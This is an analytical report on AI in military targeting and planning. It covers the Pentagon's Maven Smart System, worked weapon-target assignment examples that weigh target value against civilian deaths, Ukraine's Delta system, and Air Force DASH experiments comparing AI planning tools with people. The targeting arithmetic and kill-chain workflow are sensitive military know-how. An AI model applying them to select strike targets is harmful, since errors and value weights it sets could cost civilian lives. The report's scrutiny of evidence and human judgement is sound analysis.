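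Frequent retraining makes models harder to test. During the invasion of Ukraine, Maven's suppliers retrained algorithms overnight, and each new version could make mistakes that the previous one did not. A 90-day review is too slow to check every version, so an army has to choose between an older model with known faults and a newer one with unknown faults. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), since January 2026 a Pentagon board has been able to waive testing requirements that are not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry support removing outdated rules, but argue that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They warn that operators will learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and will work around it.

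## From a detected object to a proposed strike

Once an analyst has confirmed the software's label, the headquarters staff know that there is probably a rocket launcher beside a barn. To propose a strike, they also need to know which weapons can reach the launcher, how soon, and which other targets need the same weapons. American staffs used to gather this information by hand. According to CSIS, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work had run through eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". The Maven Smart System combines these steps in one program.

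### How Maven grew

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in 2017 and put Drew Cukor in charge. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its work on military AI. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over as the main industrial partner. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, counted at least 21 companies that had worked on the system, and the contractor ECS Federal hired and dropped suppliers depending on how well their software worked.

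The project first served intelligence analysts. Cukor wanted to connect their work to the units that fire weapons, and found an ally in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Their version became the Maven Smart System, the maps and workflows that staff see on screen. The name "Maven" by itself also covers the recognition software that sends detections to this system. The change caused friction, partly because it took money that the intelligence branch had expected to spend on analysis.

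Palantir's first contract for the Maven Smart System, in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Officials cited by CSIS and in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 20,000 in May 2025, 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Much of the latest growth followed the start of the war with Iran. The US Marine Corps, where about 5,500 people used Maven in one month last summer, opened it to all its commands on 1 October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June.

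In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. The order also moved control of the system from NGA to Stanley's office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered and did not say it was complete. The 2027 budget request includes more than $1.5 billion to extend access to Maven.

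Probasco told DefenseScoop that the new status would push the armed services to organise training and maintenance, which had lagged behind. She also worried that it could stifle a system that had grown quickly because it had little structure. In March 2026, when Maven already had tens of thousands of users, the US Army was still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. Anonymous sources also complained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) that the Pentagon has published little about results.

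### From a yellow box to a fire order

The table follows a target through Maven, based on public demonstrations and on the accounts by CSIS, Probasco, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and written reports | Choose which sources to connect and who may see them |
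| Map | Shows friendly units and possible targets on one map, which updates for all users | Decide where to look |
| Flag | Draws a yellow box around a possible target | Choose which algorithms to run, and switch off bad ones |
| Validate | Brings up other data about the same place | Confirm or reject the label |
| Rank | Lists the aircraft and other weapons that could attack, with time to strike, distance and fuel | Choose one |
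| Approve | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse the strike |
| Transmit | Sends the target and the fire order to the artillery's control system | Load and fire |
| Assess | Shows new images and stores the damage report | Judge the damage and decide whether to strike again |

A strike needs a human decision at three of these points: an analyst validates the label, an operator chooses the weapon and a commander approves the attack. The need for approval comes from military rules and the unit's workflow. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see it as a strength of such systems that users can redesign their workflows, for example by running steps in parallel. A staff in a hurry could have the operator choose a weapon while the analyst is still studying the video. This saves a few minutes, but an analyst who finds the label wrong then has to reject it after a colleague has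 already built a plan on it.

A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven could either show commanders the situation and propose targets for people to review, or become the system through which the armed forces command the attack itself. The official called the second possibility "a big deal" and thought that programme-of-record status could lead to it. The Pentagon declined to say whether Maven would become the centrepiece of its command network.

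The figures beside each weapon also influence the choice. Time, distance and fuel are easy to calculate and compare. According to CSIS, Maven includes information about civilian populations in the same display, but data on where people live doesn't show how many will be in a particular building when it is struck. An operator who sorts the list by time to strike is comparing weapons on a precise figure that may matter less than the number of people in the building.

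The system has made the handovers much faster. Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now receive them within minutes, with possible targets already marked, Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. By 2024, passing a target from the software to a firing unit took less than a minute, according to C4ISRNET. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If a team of 20 shared these equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, and a single commander who had to approve them all would have 3.6 seconds for each.

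### Choosing weapons for several targets

A list of weapons for one target doesn't show how using each weapon there would affect the other targets. Deciding which weapons to use on which targets is what mathematicians call the weapon-target assignment problem. Palantir and the Pentagon have not published how Maven ranks its options, so the example below illustrates the general problem, not Maven's method.

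Each target has a value, a number that expresses how much the commander wants to destroy it. Each weapon has a probability of missing each target. A target survives only if every weapon sent against it misses, so its chance of survival is the product of the miss probabilities. The best plan makes this sum as small as possible:

expected surviving value = sum over all targets of (value × product of the miss probabilities of the weapons sent against it)

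A plan can use only the weapons that are available, and a target that nobody attacks keeps its full value.

Suppose the launcher has a value of 10 and an ammunition depot at the edge of a village has a value of 6. The headquarters has one artillery salvo and one aircraft. The artillery fails to destroy the launcher 20 percent of the time and the depot, which has a thick roof, 80 percent of the time. The aircraft fails to destroy the launcher 10 percent of the time and the depot 20 percent. Analysts expect an average of 0.5 civilian deaths from attacking the launcher with either weapon, 1 from attacking the depot with artillery and 3 from bombing the depot with the aircraft.

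| Plan | Expected surviving value | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery on launcher, aircraft on depot | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.2 = 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Aircraft on launcher, artillery on depot | 10 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.8 = 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Both on launcher | 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 6 = 6.2 | 1 |
| Both on depot | 10 + 6 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 11.0 | 4 |

If the only goal is to minimize surviving value, the headquarters should send the aircraft to the depot, even though the aircraft is also the better weapon against the launcher. A list that ranked weapons by their chance of hitting the launcher would put the aircraft first. Staff who followed that list would have only the artillery left for the depot, and the surviving value would be 5.8 instead of 3.2.

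People can compare four plans without a computer, but with 20 weapons and 20 targets there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, ways to assign each weapon a target. Even software can't check that many plans one by one. It can instead discard large groups of poor plans at once, or accept a good plan that may not be the best.

The best plan depends on the target values, which come from the commander's judgement and not from any image. If the commander raises the launcher's value from 10 to 30 because it threatens a town, and the weapons' accuracy stays the same, the best plan is to send both weapons against the launcher. That leaves 6.6, compared with 7.2 if the aircraft goes to the depot.

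People also have to set the limits on civilian harm. Suppose the commander forbids any single attack that would kill more than two civilians on average. The aircraft can then no longer attack the depot, so the program recommends sending the aircraft to the launcher and the artillery to the depot, with a surviving value of 5.8. Sending both weapons to the launcher is only slightly worse, at 6.2, and would kill 1 civilian on average instead of 1.5. The program doesn't account for this difference because it only checks whether the harm from each attack is within the limit.

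The staff could instead add a penalty for each expected death. At 1.5 points per death, attacking the launcher with both weapons becomes the best of the four plans (6.2 + 1.5 × 1 = 7.7). Somebody then has to decide how much target value a civilian life is worth, and the law of armed conflict sets no such number. In either case, somebody must make a moral judgement before the program can start calculating, and an operator who sees only the ranked plans may not know who made it or when.

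The probabilities can be wrong too. With both weapons aimed at the launcher, the program calculates that it has a 2 percent chance of survival, assuming that the weapons miss for unrelated reasons. But both would miss if the launcher had driven away. If there is a 10 percent chance of that, the launcher's chance of survival is about 12 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02). The formula also doesn't account for mislabelled targets. If the supposed launcher is a timber lorry, the program still counts its destruction as a gain of 10 points.

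### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to MeriTalk, the series began in 2020 as an artillery exercise in which software searched images of wide areas and passed possible targets digitally to a firing unit. The first test went badly, according to a soldier who spoke to Probasco's team.

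The corps improved the system in cycles of about 90 days. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the software, noted what annoyed them and changed the software for the next exercise. Each exercise started with simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets. The soldiers also learned when to distrust the software. They noticed one algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it, and they switched off others that had become less accurate. The exercises continue. *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) describes one in December 2025, in which soldiers, airmen and marines tested drones and defences against drones while sharing target data through Maven.

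Probasco reported in 2024 that the corps had matched the performance of the American team that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell, while the team in Iraq "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Later accounts repeat this one finding but date the corps's performance differently. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place it in 2022, and CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

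The two numbers may not count the same kind of work. The 20 people worked inside the targeting cell, while the 2,000 seem to include people who supported the cell in Iraq from elsewhere. The corps also had support from company engineers, satellite operators and people who labelled training images. If 80 of them did work that the Iraq figure includes, the reduction in staff would be 20 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, which is still very large.

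The team in Iraq also worked in a war, against an enemy who moved and hid and with civilians near many of the targets, while the corps fired at practice targets. Two decades of progress in satellites, digital networks and guided weapons would also have reduced the staff needed, even without AI. To separate these effects, the corps would have to run the same exercise twice, once with Maven's algorithms and once with only its maps and messages, and nobody has published such a comparison.

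The public record of these exercises doesn't show how accurate the targeting was. Probasco's study aimed to explain how the corps had developed Maven and deliberately left out operational details, so it doesn't give the number of targets the 20 people processed, how many they misidentified or missed, or how much civilian harm they would have caused. It is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, most of whom had helped to develop or run the system, and on a visit to one development exercise in June 2023. General Michael Kurilla, who led the corps in the early years, judged the project by how efficiently it handled targets. The evidence that it became efficient is fairly good, but it doesn't show whether the team chose the right targets.

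### Where the 72 hours go

Scarlet Dragon mainly concerned artillery, which can often fire from where it stands. Air strikes take more coordination, and the 72-hour US cycle for planning them, the air tasking cycle, runs as follows:

| Hours before the day of the strikes | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into objectives for the air force | Air operations directive |
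| 60 to 36 | Develop, propose and rank targets | Ranked target list |
| 48 to 18 | Match targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling | Master air attack plan, about 24 hours before |
| 18 to 12 | Add call signs, radio frequencies, refuelling times and routes | Air tasking order |
| 12 to 0 | Units prepare their aircraft and crews | Aircraft ready to fly |

Developing targets and matching them with aircraft take up 42 of the 72 hours, from hour 60 to hour 18.

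Much of this time goes into keeping the staff's spreadsheets and slides consistent. Secrecy rules and poor connections often force commands to keep separate copies, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, and staff have to reconcile them. Mistakes can kill people. For example, if new intelligence moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner using yesterday's spreadsheet may still assign an aircraft to it.

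Matching targets with aircraft is a larger version of the assignment problem. The ranked list closes 36 hours before the day of the strikes, and adding a target after that can disrupt the whole plan, because an aircraft has to leave another mission, its tanker has to fly somewhere else, and the escorts need new times. Software can work through such changes quickly, and delivery companies such as UPS and FedEx solve similar scheduling problems every day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect that software could cut the matching step from 12 to 18 hours down to a few hours, including human review. They would have experienced people choose the weapon for each target and the tactics for each mission.

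If the matching took 3 hours instead of 18 and everything else stayed the same, the cycle would still last 57 hours. Larger savings depend on also replacing the spreadsheets in the earlier stages.

The software also needs facts that no central database holds. In one example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a target requires four long-range missiles. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, and two pilots are free. Only the squadron keeps a record of whether those pilots are qualified to fire this missile, so somebody has to ask. If the program treats them as qualified without checking, its plan may be impossible to carry out. In the example with the depot, the best plan left an expected value of 3.2. If the aircraft's crew turned out to be unqualified and nobody replaced them, the depot would not be hit and the figure would be 8.

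Almost every unit has such records, but their owners are often reluctant to share them because they fear that outsiders will misread the data or find errors. The Pentagon recognised the problem 20 years ago and has issued orders about it ever since. It now shares intelligence and the positions of its own units fairly well, but has made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, repairs, trucks and crew qualifications. Another order, in January 2026, required all parts of the Pentagon to open their data to AI.

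Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a system that does not exist yet, and they base their expected time savings on artillery and commercial deliveries. A delivery company can order its own depots to report stock in a common format, and no one attacks its vans. An air force loses aircraft and runways during the day it has planned for, so its records go out of date faster. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that leaders who see the routine work shrink may cut the time for difficult judgements too.

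If supplies can't keep up, faster targeting just moves the delay to resupply. Artillery units report their ammunition up to 72 hours ahead, and these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. A battery may receive targets in under a minute but have no ammunition left. After the strikes on Iran, Stanley said the Pentagon needed to plan operations using a 90-day picture of its munitions. The Pentagon is now adding supply and readiness data to Maven.

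### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine developed its equivalent, Delta, from the front line upwards. Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteer drone operators and programmers, started the work after Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014, and the government formally adopted the system in February 2023. Delta runs in a web browser, so soldiers can open it on a laptop, tablet or phone.

Drone crews, scouts and fixed cameras supply much of the information for a shared map of enemy positions and equipment. Allies contribute satellite images, and civilians can report what they see through a chatbot on their phones. Users can also watch live drone video through a module called Vezha, exchange messages and plan drone flights. Recognition software marks vehicles in some of the video.

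If a Ukrainian crew found the truck by the barn, it could mark the position on the map and share the video with its battalion. An officer there would check the video and ask an artillery or attack-drone unit to strike. Gunners often calculate their fire in a separate program, Kropyva. The drone would film the result, and the crew would log it in Delta. All of this can happen within one brigade, so the people who approve the attack may know the valley well. However, they may not have a legal adviser or a specialist in civilian harm with them.

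A battalion with two attack drones and one mortar hardly needs a program to rank them. At this level, Delta is useful mainly because it shows everyone the same targets. Maven's ranked options are more useful to a large headquarters, which has many weapons and often doesn't know which are available.

Having thousands of contributors also leads to duplicate reports and security risks. In December 2022 Ukraine's cyber-defence team reported that attackers had sent Delta users fake requests to update their security certificates. Users who followed the instructions would have installed software that steals files.

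The points that Ukrainian units earn for logging verified results serve as rough target values. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a mobile rocket launcher up to 50, and the government raised the reward for killing a soldier from 6 to 12. A crew that wants new drones may therefore prefer striking a tank to spending an hour watching an empty road, even if its commander needs to know about the road. But the crew does report its results, which the Pentagon cannot count on its own squadrons to do.

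## How AI drafts and compares battle plans

Choosing a weapon is only part of a plan. An aircraft also needs a route, a take-off time, enough fuel and perhaps a second aircraft to jam enemy radars. A course of action sets all this out, and staff usually prepare several so the commander can compare them.

### From the commander's intent to a ranked list

Planning software starts with the commander's intent, meaning what the operation should achieve, and the limits on how to achieve it. Suppose the commander wants an aircraft to bomb an ammunition depot within 90 minutes, with at most a 5 percent chance of losing the aircraft and at least 1,000 kg of fuel left when it lands. The program generates candidate plans by combining the available options. Ten routes, six take-off times, four weapons and five sets of supporting aircraft already give 1,200 combinations.

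The program then checks each candidate against the limits. The table shows five candidates for an aircraft that carries 8,000 kg of fuel, burns 5 kg per kilometre and flies at 800 km/h.

| Plan | Time to target | Fuel left on landing | Chance of loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: direct route, 500 km each way | 38 min | 3,000 kg | 8% | Rejected as too risky |
| B: northern detour, 650 km each way | 49 min | 1,500 kg | 3% | Passes |
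| C: southern detour, 800 km each way | 60 min | 0 kg | 1% | Rejected for lack of fuel |
| D: southern detour, taking on 4,000 kg from a tanker | 85 min | 4,000 kg | 1% | Passes |
| E: direct route, after waiting for a jamming aircraft | 100 min | 3,000 kg | 2% | Rejected as too late |

Finally, the program ranks the remaining plans. Plan B arrives 36 minutes earlier than D but is 2 percentage points riskier, so D ranks first only if the commander would wait more than 18 minutes to reduce the risk by one point. Somebody has to tell the program how long the commander would wait. Plan D also has only five minutes to spare, and a ranking based on expected times would not show how easily a late tanker could ruin it.

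Both surviving plans could still be useless. If the aircraft carries a heat-seeking weapon and thick cloud covers the depot, the weapon may not find its target. The program had no rule about cloud, so it could not reject either plan.

### Why search programs and language models fail differently

The program in this example is a search program, which works through combinations of known items and calculates the consequences of each. An optimisation program does the same but uses shortcuts to avoid checking every combination. Both kinds always calculate fuel correctly if their data are correct. They typically fail by producing a plan that satisfies every rule but ignores something nobody wrote down. Errors in the data also do more damage than one might expect. If a new air-defence site is missing from the database, the route past it looks safer than it is, so the program is more likely to choose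 it.

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. It can take an order in ordinary prose and write a plan in the same form, so no one has to turn the order into numbers first. One early planner based on a language model was COA-GPT, from 2024. Commanders gave it a mission as text or images and received courses of action within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025).

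A language model can write "refuel from the tanker at 03:10" when there is no tanker. The mistake reads like a correct instruction, and the next run may produce a different one. A search program choosing from a list of real tankers can't make this error. Developers therefore use a language model to draft plans and a calculation or simulation to test them. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents turn the commander's intent into detailed actions step by step, and a simulated opponent then tries to defeat the plan. Its mission success was 19.4 percent better than that of a language model planning in a single step, and its average cost was 41.7 percent lower. These results come from simulation, which can miss real conditions. For example, a simulator that doesn't model clouds could approve a heat-seeking weapon for a day when clouds would hide the target.

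Omissions by a language model may be a bigger problem than inventions such as nonexistent tankers. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Military planners wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. They also wrote 1,257 specific requirements for the models' briefs. Another language model marked the briefs, and its marks agreed with those of four trained planners about as well as the planners agreed with one another, which was only moderately.

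The best model got 62 percent of the items right. On average across the models, briefs included 58 percent of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49 percent of those that had to be pieced together from several facts, and 33 percent of those that had to be inferred. About 60 percent of the failures were plain omissions, and fewer than 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one crisis, set around Cuba, the documents named seven partner governments, but a brief mentioned only "willing regional partners", which would not look wrong to an officer reading it.

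Each brief also made three to five of the mistakes that the planners had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as a fact, and about two of these were critical. Giving the models more time to reason changed their scores little and sometimes lowered them. One model's safety filter cut off every brief on one crisis and most on another, which would be a serious fault in a headquarters. The test has no human baseline because a planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief, so nobody knows whether a real staff would score 62 percent or 95 percent.

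### The DASH experiments of 2025

The US Air Force has directly compared people with planning software. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers built tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and tested the tools in simulated combat. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and each sprint dealt with one, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

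| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide what could be done about an object | Choose weapons for a target | Draft complete courses of action |
| Software teams | 4 companies, 1 military | 6 companies, 1 military | 6 companies, 1 military |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Under 10 seconds per recommendation | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
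| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | Not published |
| Validity | Errors about as common as people's | Errors about as common as people's | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, attributes the improvement to the software. But practice may explain some of it, because the runs with the tools came second.

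DASH 2 covered the choice of weapon, including Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber capabilities that Air Force personnel rarely deal with. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

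*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, an article in The War Zone, quotes Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the experiments. Claude recalled that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. But Claude said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. For example, the software had proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

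Both accounts can be true, because more options contain more errors at the same error rate. Suppose that 70 percent of options are valid, whoever produces them. A set of three human options would then include about one bad option, and a set of ten machine options would include about three. The companies with 6,000 solutions averaged 300 per problem, of which 90 would be bad. A battle manager who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to check all 300.

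The published speeds are inconsistent. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. A battle manager interviewed for the same article remembered the unaided process taking about ten minutes. The Air Force may have timed different things, such as the calculation alone and the whole decision.

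### Can the best tool really plan twice as well as people?

In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British operators had an hour to solve problems such as planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. The tools took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and which aircraft and weapons to combine.

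The comparison is between the best AI tool and the human teams as a whole. The Air Force hasn't published scores for the other tools or for the best human team. Choosing the top scorer after the test also favors tools that got lucky. If seven tools each produced 30 plans, and every plan had an 80 percent chance of being valid, the top score would average about 90 percent. Luck of that size could not explain a 49-point gap, but it could make the best tool look better than it is. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a foundation to build on.

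Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the conditions also favoured the software. The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of background, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance, and people forgot some of it under pressure. The company with the winning tool had converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form its software could use. A real staff would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed, and the under-a-minute figure probably excludes the time it takes.

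These conditions are partly realistic, because tired people do face unfamiliar problems in war, and a tool that stores every missile's range would help them. But the 48 percent figure comes from people working outside their speciality without their usual systems, so it is a poor estimate of how often experienced planners make unworkable plans.

Another weakness is that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added events such as airfield closures and delays by hand. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, described weather in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* as an important part of the experiment, whereas Ohlund said it "wasn't a primary focus". Closing an airfield by hand doesn't test for the error General Claude had described after DASH 2, which was failing to account for cloud that can blind an infrared weapon.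 Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but the Air Force has not published how many plans the team examined or how it looked for hallucinations.

All these figures come from the organisation that ran the experiment and wants to buy such tools. It has not released the plans or its rules for calling one valid, so outsiders cannot rescore the plans. But Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

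For decision support, it would be more useful to compare people with the tool to people without it. A crew using the best tool might correct the tool's remaining errors and do better than 97 percent, or might replace good plans with worse ones. The published DASH 3 figures cover only plans made by machines and plans made by people.

### The 2026 rounds

Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps that the Air Force's model requires for an executable plan. If software performed all 13, got each one right 97 percent of the time and nobody corrected its errors between steps, about 67 percent of plans would be error-free (0.97¹³).

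The Air Force began to connect the steps in May 2026, in an experiment called MASH. The software first proposed what could be done about a target, then matched weapons to each action, and finally added supporting aircraft and other support. Each step could use a different company's tool, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task could now complete five or six in that time. The slower time was from a week earlier, so the team had also had a week's practice.

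Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing but that early trends matched the previous successes (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). The Air Force has published no validity figures for MASH, so outsiders cannot tell how far an error in the first tool carries through to the finished plan.

In another DASH round in July, a Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the simulation. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund described a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what commanders face, but they make "97 percent valid" harder to define because experts may disagree about which plans are good. The September release on this round gives no figures for speed or validity.

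### Language models inside Maven

The Maven Smart System already includes language models, but most of their known uses are more modest than drafting a whole battle plan. Staff can ask about the battlefield in plain language instead of setting filters on a map. The models can also search thousands of detections from the image-recognition software for patterns over time, such as trucks that visit the same barn every third night. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

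CSIS, which reviewed unpublished material from Palantir, lists other tools that work with documents. One analyses files that users upload, another is for building assistants with access to a unit's own information, and a third helps staff find the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies. In a 2023 demonstration, Palantir also showed an assistant proposing courses of action, but the demonstration illustrated features the company was still planning.

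These models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, which has no connection with the general. During a dispute over terms of use, the Pentagon prepared to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October 2026, according to DefenseScoop, so the questions may now go to a different model. The models in the planners' test differed in how much they left out and how many serious mistakes they made, which suggests that staff who had learned one model's weaknesses would have to learn another's.

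The main claim about speed comes from an unnamed NGA official quoted in Manson's book. The official said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, the two would make targeting 50 times faster. Neither the book's account, as CSIS relays it, nor any published test explains what the official measured.

A fivefold gain is possible only if the models speed up most of the work, since they would have to save 48 minutes of a 60-minute process. That is plausible for an analyst who spends most of the day gathering reports. A whole strike also includes checking the target, estimating civilian harm and waiting for approval, so a fivefold gain there is less plausible unless those steps get shorter too.

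### What a list of options does to a choice

More options can help a commander who would otherwise consider only familiar ones. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, said that he would automatically think of using a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, but that a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Ohlund argues that generating many plans lets a commander carry out some and keep others open as the situation changes.

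Mucheberger also admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. This is a problem for the whole idea, because operators are least able to check the options that add most to their own knowledge. A specialist in satellites or cyber operations could check them, if one is available, but that takes time.

A commander carries out only one or a few plans, so a high share of valid plans matters less than it seems. If people draft three plans and each has an independent 48 percent chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 86 percent (1 − 0.52³), though they still have to recognise which one. A set of 300 machine-made plans will almost certainly include a good one, but finding it depends on the ranking. In practice the commander chooses among the top few, after the program's weights for time, risk and fuel have eliminated the rest.

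A long list of plans can also offer little real choice. Forty plans to bomb the depot tonight that differ only by route and take-off time all rest on the assumptions that it still holds ammunition and that destroying it is worth the risk to the village. Waiting, or sending a drone for another look, appears on the list only if developers have included it as a possible action. The first DASH experiment covered actions other than attack, such as rescue and resupply, but a tool that only matches weapons to targets starts after someone has decided to strike.

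Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that with a human on the loop, the computer would make and rank all the recommendations, and the person would "just make some final decisions". Under the usual definition, this person is still in the loop because nothing happens without their approval, but they no longer help decide what the choices are. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that MASH aims to give the right commander the best possible "menu of decisions".

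Software could offer a wider choice if it showed a few different kinds of plan, always included the option to wait, and listed the assumptions the plans share. Staff could also sketch their own plan before opening the list, which would take up some of the time saved but give them something to compare with the software's plans. The Air Force could test this by giving some crews the list immediately and others only after ten minutes, then comparing how many different kinds of plan each group considered and how good its final choice was.

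## AI advice on strategy and escalation

If the ammunition depot is just inside a neighbouring country that has nuclear weapons, bombing it becomes a strategic decision, because the neighbour might treat the attack as the start of a wider war. Planning software can still find a safe route to the depot, but the government will also want to know how the neighbour would respond. Officials can ask a language model that question as easily as a planner can ask about fuel, but the answer is much harder to check.

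### Why strategy is harder to support than tactics

An AI advising on strategy has few past cases to learn from. Recognition software may train on 10,000 labelled images, whereas nuclear-armed states have faced one another in perhaps 20 serious crises, none of which ended in nuclear use. That record is weak evidence that such crises are safe. If each had carried a 14 percent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance that all 20 ended without it (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb see the "sweet spot" for AI where data are plentiful and people can be confident in the predictions, according to *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, The Strategy Bridge's review of their book.

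The few cases also go out of date because opponents adapt. If a government learns that the other side's software treats a certain troop movement as a bluff, it can use that movement to prepare a real attack.

Aims are also harder to agree on in strategy than in targeting. Everyone on an artillery staff wants the enemy launcher to stop firing, but ministers may disagree about whether to recover a lost province or end the war before winter. No program can rank their options until someone decides which aim comes first.

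Feedback on strategic advice comes slowly, if at all. A gunner sees within minutes where a shell landed, but if a government raids a neighbouring country's depot and the neighbour does nothing, it may have backed down or it may be preparing its response. The government cannot rerun the crisis to find out whether a protest note would have worked better.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay built a general argument on difficulties like these. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes people more important in war. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

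1. A decision combines data about a situation, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about which action best serves one's goals and values, and the action itself. This breakdown comes from a summary by Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches.
2. Machine learning makes predictions cheaper.
3. When something becomes cheap, whatever people need to use it becomes more valuable. Cheap drones increase the demand for batteries, and cheap predictions increase the demand for good data and clear judgement.
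4. War often lacks both. Enemies hide and deceive, and commanders disagree about what matters.
5. Human judgement therefore becomes more important as armies rely on AI, above all where data are poor or aims disputed.

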